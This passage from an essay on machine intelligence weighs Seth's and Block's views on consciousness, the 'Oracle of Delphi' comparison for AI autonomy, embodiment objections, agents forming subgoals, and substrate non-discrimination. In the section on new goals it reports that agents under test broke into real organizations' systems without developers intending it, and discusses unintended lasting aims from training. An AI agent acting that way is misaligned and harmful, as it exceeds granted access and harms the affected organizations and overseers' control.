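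Seth suggests that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they know they are conscious, think they are intelligent and feel they are special. Even technical vocabulary encourages this assumption. When a language model makes something up, people say that it "hallucinates", a word that in humans refers mainly to altered experience. Seth would prefer "confabulates", because it describes something a person does, inventing a story without realizing it, rather than something a person experiences.

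He allows that, in practice, some kinds of intelligence may need consciousness and some kinds of consciousness may need intelligence. For example, to feel regret rather than just disappointment, a creature probably has to be able to compare what it did with what it might have done.

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) defends a similar doubt about machine consciousness. Pelczar places Block at the organicist end of his line, but Block described a more moderate view in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He said he cares about mechanism rather than material. An abacus and an electronic calculator add by different mechanisms, and that sort of difference might matter to consciousness, but whether the abacus is made of iron or wood would not matter. He also said he has no strong evidence for a biological requirement and finds it only as plausible as the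 alternative.

In the same interview, Block distinguished reasoning from experience. A computer can carry out computations that correspond to the freezing of water without anything freezing. Block thinks a computer may likewise carry out the computations that correspond to consciousness without being conscious. But he thinks there is a good case that a machine which carries out the computations involved in reasoning really is reasoning. This is consistent with his verdict on the lookup table, which doesn't carry out those computations.

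His evidence that biology matters to consciousness includes a comparison of animal nervous systems. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that works mostly by electrical signals alone. Every animal that people seriously consider conscious uses both electrical and chemical signals. But this combination might have spread because it makes learning more flexible, and it might have no special connection to experience.

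That possibility would connect consciousness to competence again. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of the view that consciousness needs biology. One, close to Cao's position, is that ordinary computers lack some important functional capacity. Anyone who holds this version should expect conscious animals to outperform computers at something, and should say what it is. If computers then proved good at it too, the argument against their being conscious would fail. A sceptic can avoid this test by saying that the missing ingredient makes no difference to performance, but then its absence gives no reason to doubt that a machine is intelligent.

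Another critic, Kleiner, argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. But even if Seth is wrong about consciousness, his distinction between being conscious and being intelligent would still hold.

### The Oracle of Delphi

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They admit that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. Even agents that write software typically start only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. They accept that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

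They give a similar answer to critics who say that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They think critics who require AI to have a body show an anthropocentric bias.

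Readers of Daily Nous objected to these replies. Will Conner, who says he is no expert, pointed out that people who think intelligence requires a body seldom mean a *human* body, and that many of them call some molluscs intelligent. They think a body matters because an intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. He added that Hawking had a body throughout his life. (Hawking also learned to talk, read and do physics before his illness took away most of his movement.) Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and suggested that they can therefore hardly accuse critics of anthropocentrism for pointing to human tasks that involve movement.

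Story's objection is good against that definition, but it wouldn't apply to one that didn't mention humans. Conner's point about feedback is more important, and it probably counts in favour of agents. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes the program is responding to feedback, though from a small and artificial part of the world. The alien on the radio also gets feedback if it can ask questions. An oracle that never learned what happened after it answered would get none, so the comparison with Delphi makes language-model agents look more passive than they are.

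### New goals in new situations

Conner also suggests that any generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Bruiger likewise says that solving problems is a different skill from finding problems worth solving. A night watchman who has been told to check the doors, and keeps checking them when he smells smoke, lacks something we would ordinarily call intelligence.

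But the watchman who calls the fire brigade adopts his new goal to serve an older one. He knows that his employer wants the doors checked to protect the building, and he sees that the building now needs something else. He needs to understand what his instructions are for, and an agent could understand that even if all its instructions came from somebody else. The Oracle would need the same understanding. If a visitor asked what to do about his debts, a good answer would depend on working out what he wanted his money for.

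The evidence from 2026 concerns subordinate goals of this kind. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why its website is losing orders. The agent may decide to read the error log, notice that the failures happen around midnight, suspect that a clock is wrong, write a test for that, and drop the idea when the clock turns out to be right. The shop gave it one goal, and it set the others itself. Coding agents routinely work this way when they fix bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had broken into real organizations' systems, which the developers hadn't intended.

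That is good evidence that agents form new goals while pursuing one they already have. It is much weaker evidence that they have final goals of their own, because even a drastic and unwelcome act may be only a means of completing the task. Training could still have given an agent lasting aims that nobody intended. To establish this, researchers would want to see the agent pursue the same thing across many unrelated tasks, even when doing so made it worse at what it had been told to do.

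Does a general intelligence need final goals of its own? Humans have final goals, but we got hunger from evolution and many of our ambitions from our parents and neighbours. If a goal counts as someone's own only when nothing and no one else produced it, then people have no goals of their own. Roli and colleagues avoid this difficulty by tying an organism's goals to its need to maintain itself, but we would still need an argument that having such goals affects what a system can do.

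Bruiger argues that an AI that isn't an artificial organism is a tool, and that a tool shows only the intelligence of whoever designed or uses it. That is true of a lookup table, but not of an agent that finds a fault neither its developers nor its user could find. Such an agent achieves the user's goal with intelligence the user doesn't have.

The case for requiring final goals is stronger on Negarestani's view, because he counts weighing values among the abilities that make up general intelligence. By that standard, an agent that could improve its methods but never question its ends would fall short. If general intelligence is defined as competence, however, the source of an agent's final goal makes no difference. An agent without final goals would do nothing unless someone gave it a task, which is a limitation, but it might succeed at nearly any task it was given.

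### Sapient, sentient or both

In the interview with Carroll, Block called it an open possibility that many simple organisms have experiences but not very good cognition, and that some machines will have access consciousness but no experiences. In this report's terms, such organisms would be sentient but hardly sapient, and such machines might be sapient but not sentient. Pelczar mentions that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that existing language models are cognitive agents similar to us, but stop short of calling them conscious.

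Block's 2025 paper also explains why the case for consciousness in animals competes with the case for it in machines. Adult humans are the only clear case of consciousness, so we have to judge other candidates by their similarity to us. A language-model agent looks like a better candidate than a crab if we look for similarly sophisticated information processing, but the crab looks better if we look for similar biological mechanisms. Neither comparison settles how intelligent the crab or the agent is, which we can find out only by studying what they can do and how they do it.

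People who don't distinguish an agent's ability to plan from its capacity to feel may conclude that it can't really plan because they are sure it feels nothing, and then be surprised by what it does. They may also conclude that it suffers because its planning impresses them. People are unlikely to agree soon about whether AI can feel. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers found that 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

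Moral status depends more directly on feeling. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, on which two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. They compare material to skin colour, which makes no moral difference either. The principle applies only if the two beings' experiences are the same, so it does not support functionalism, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Seth and Block could accept it and still doubt that any computer meets this condition. The principle also does not determine how intelligent a being is. Under it, a silicon machine with a crow's abilities and experiences would have the same moral status as a crow, however intelligent crows turn out to be.
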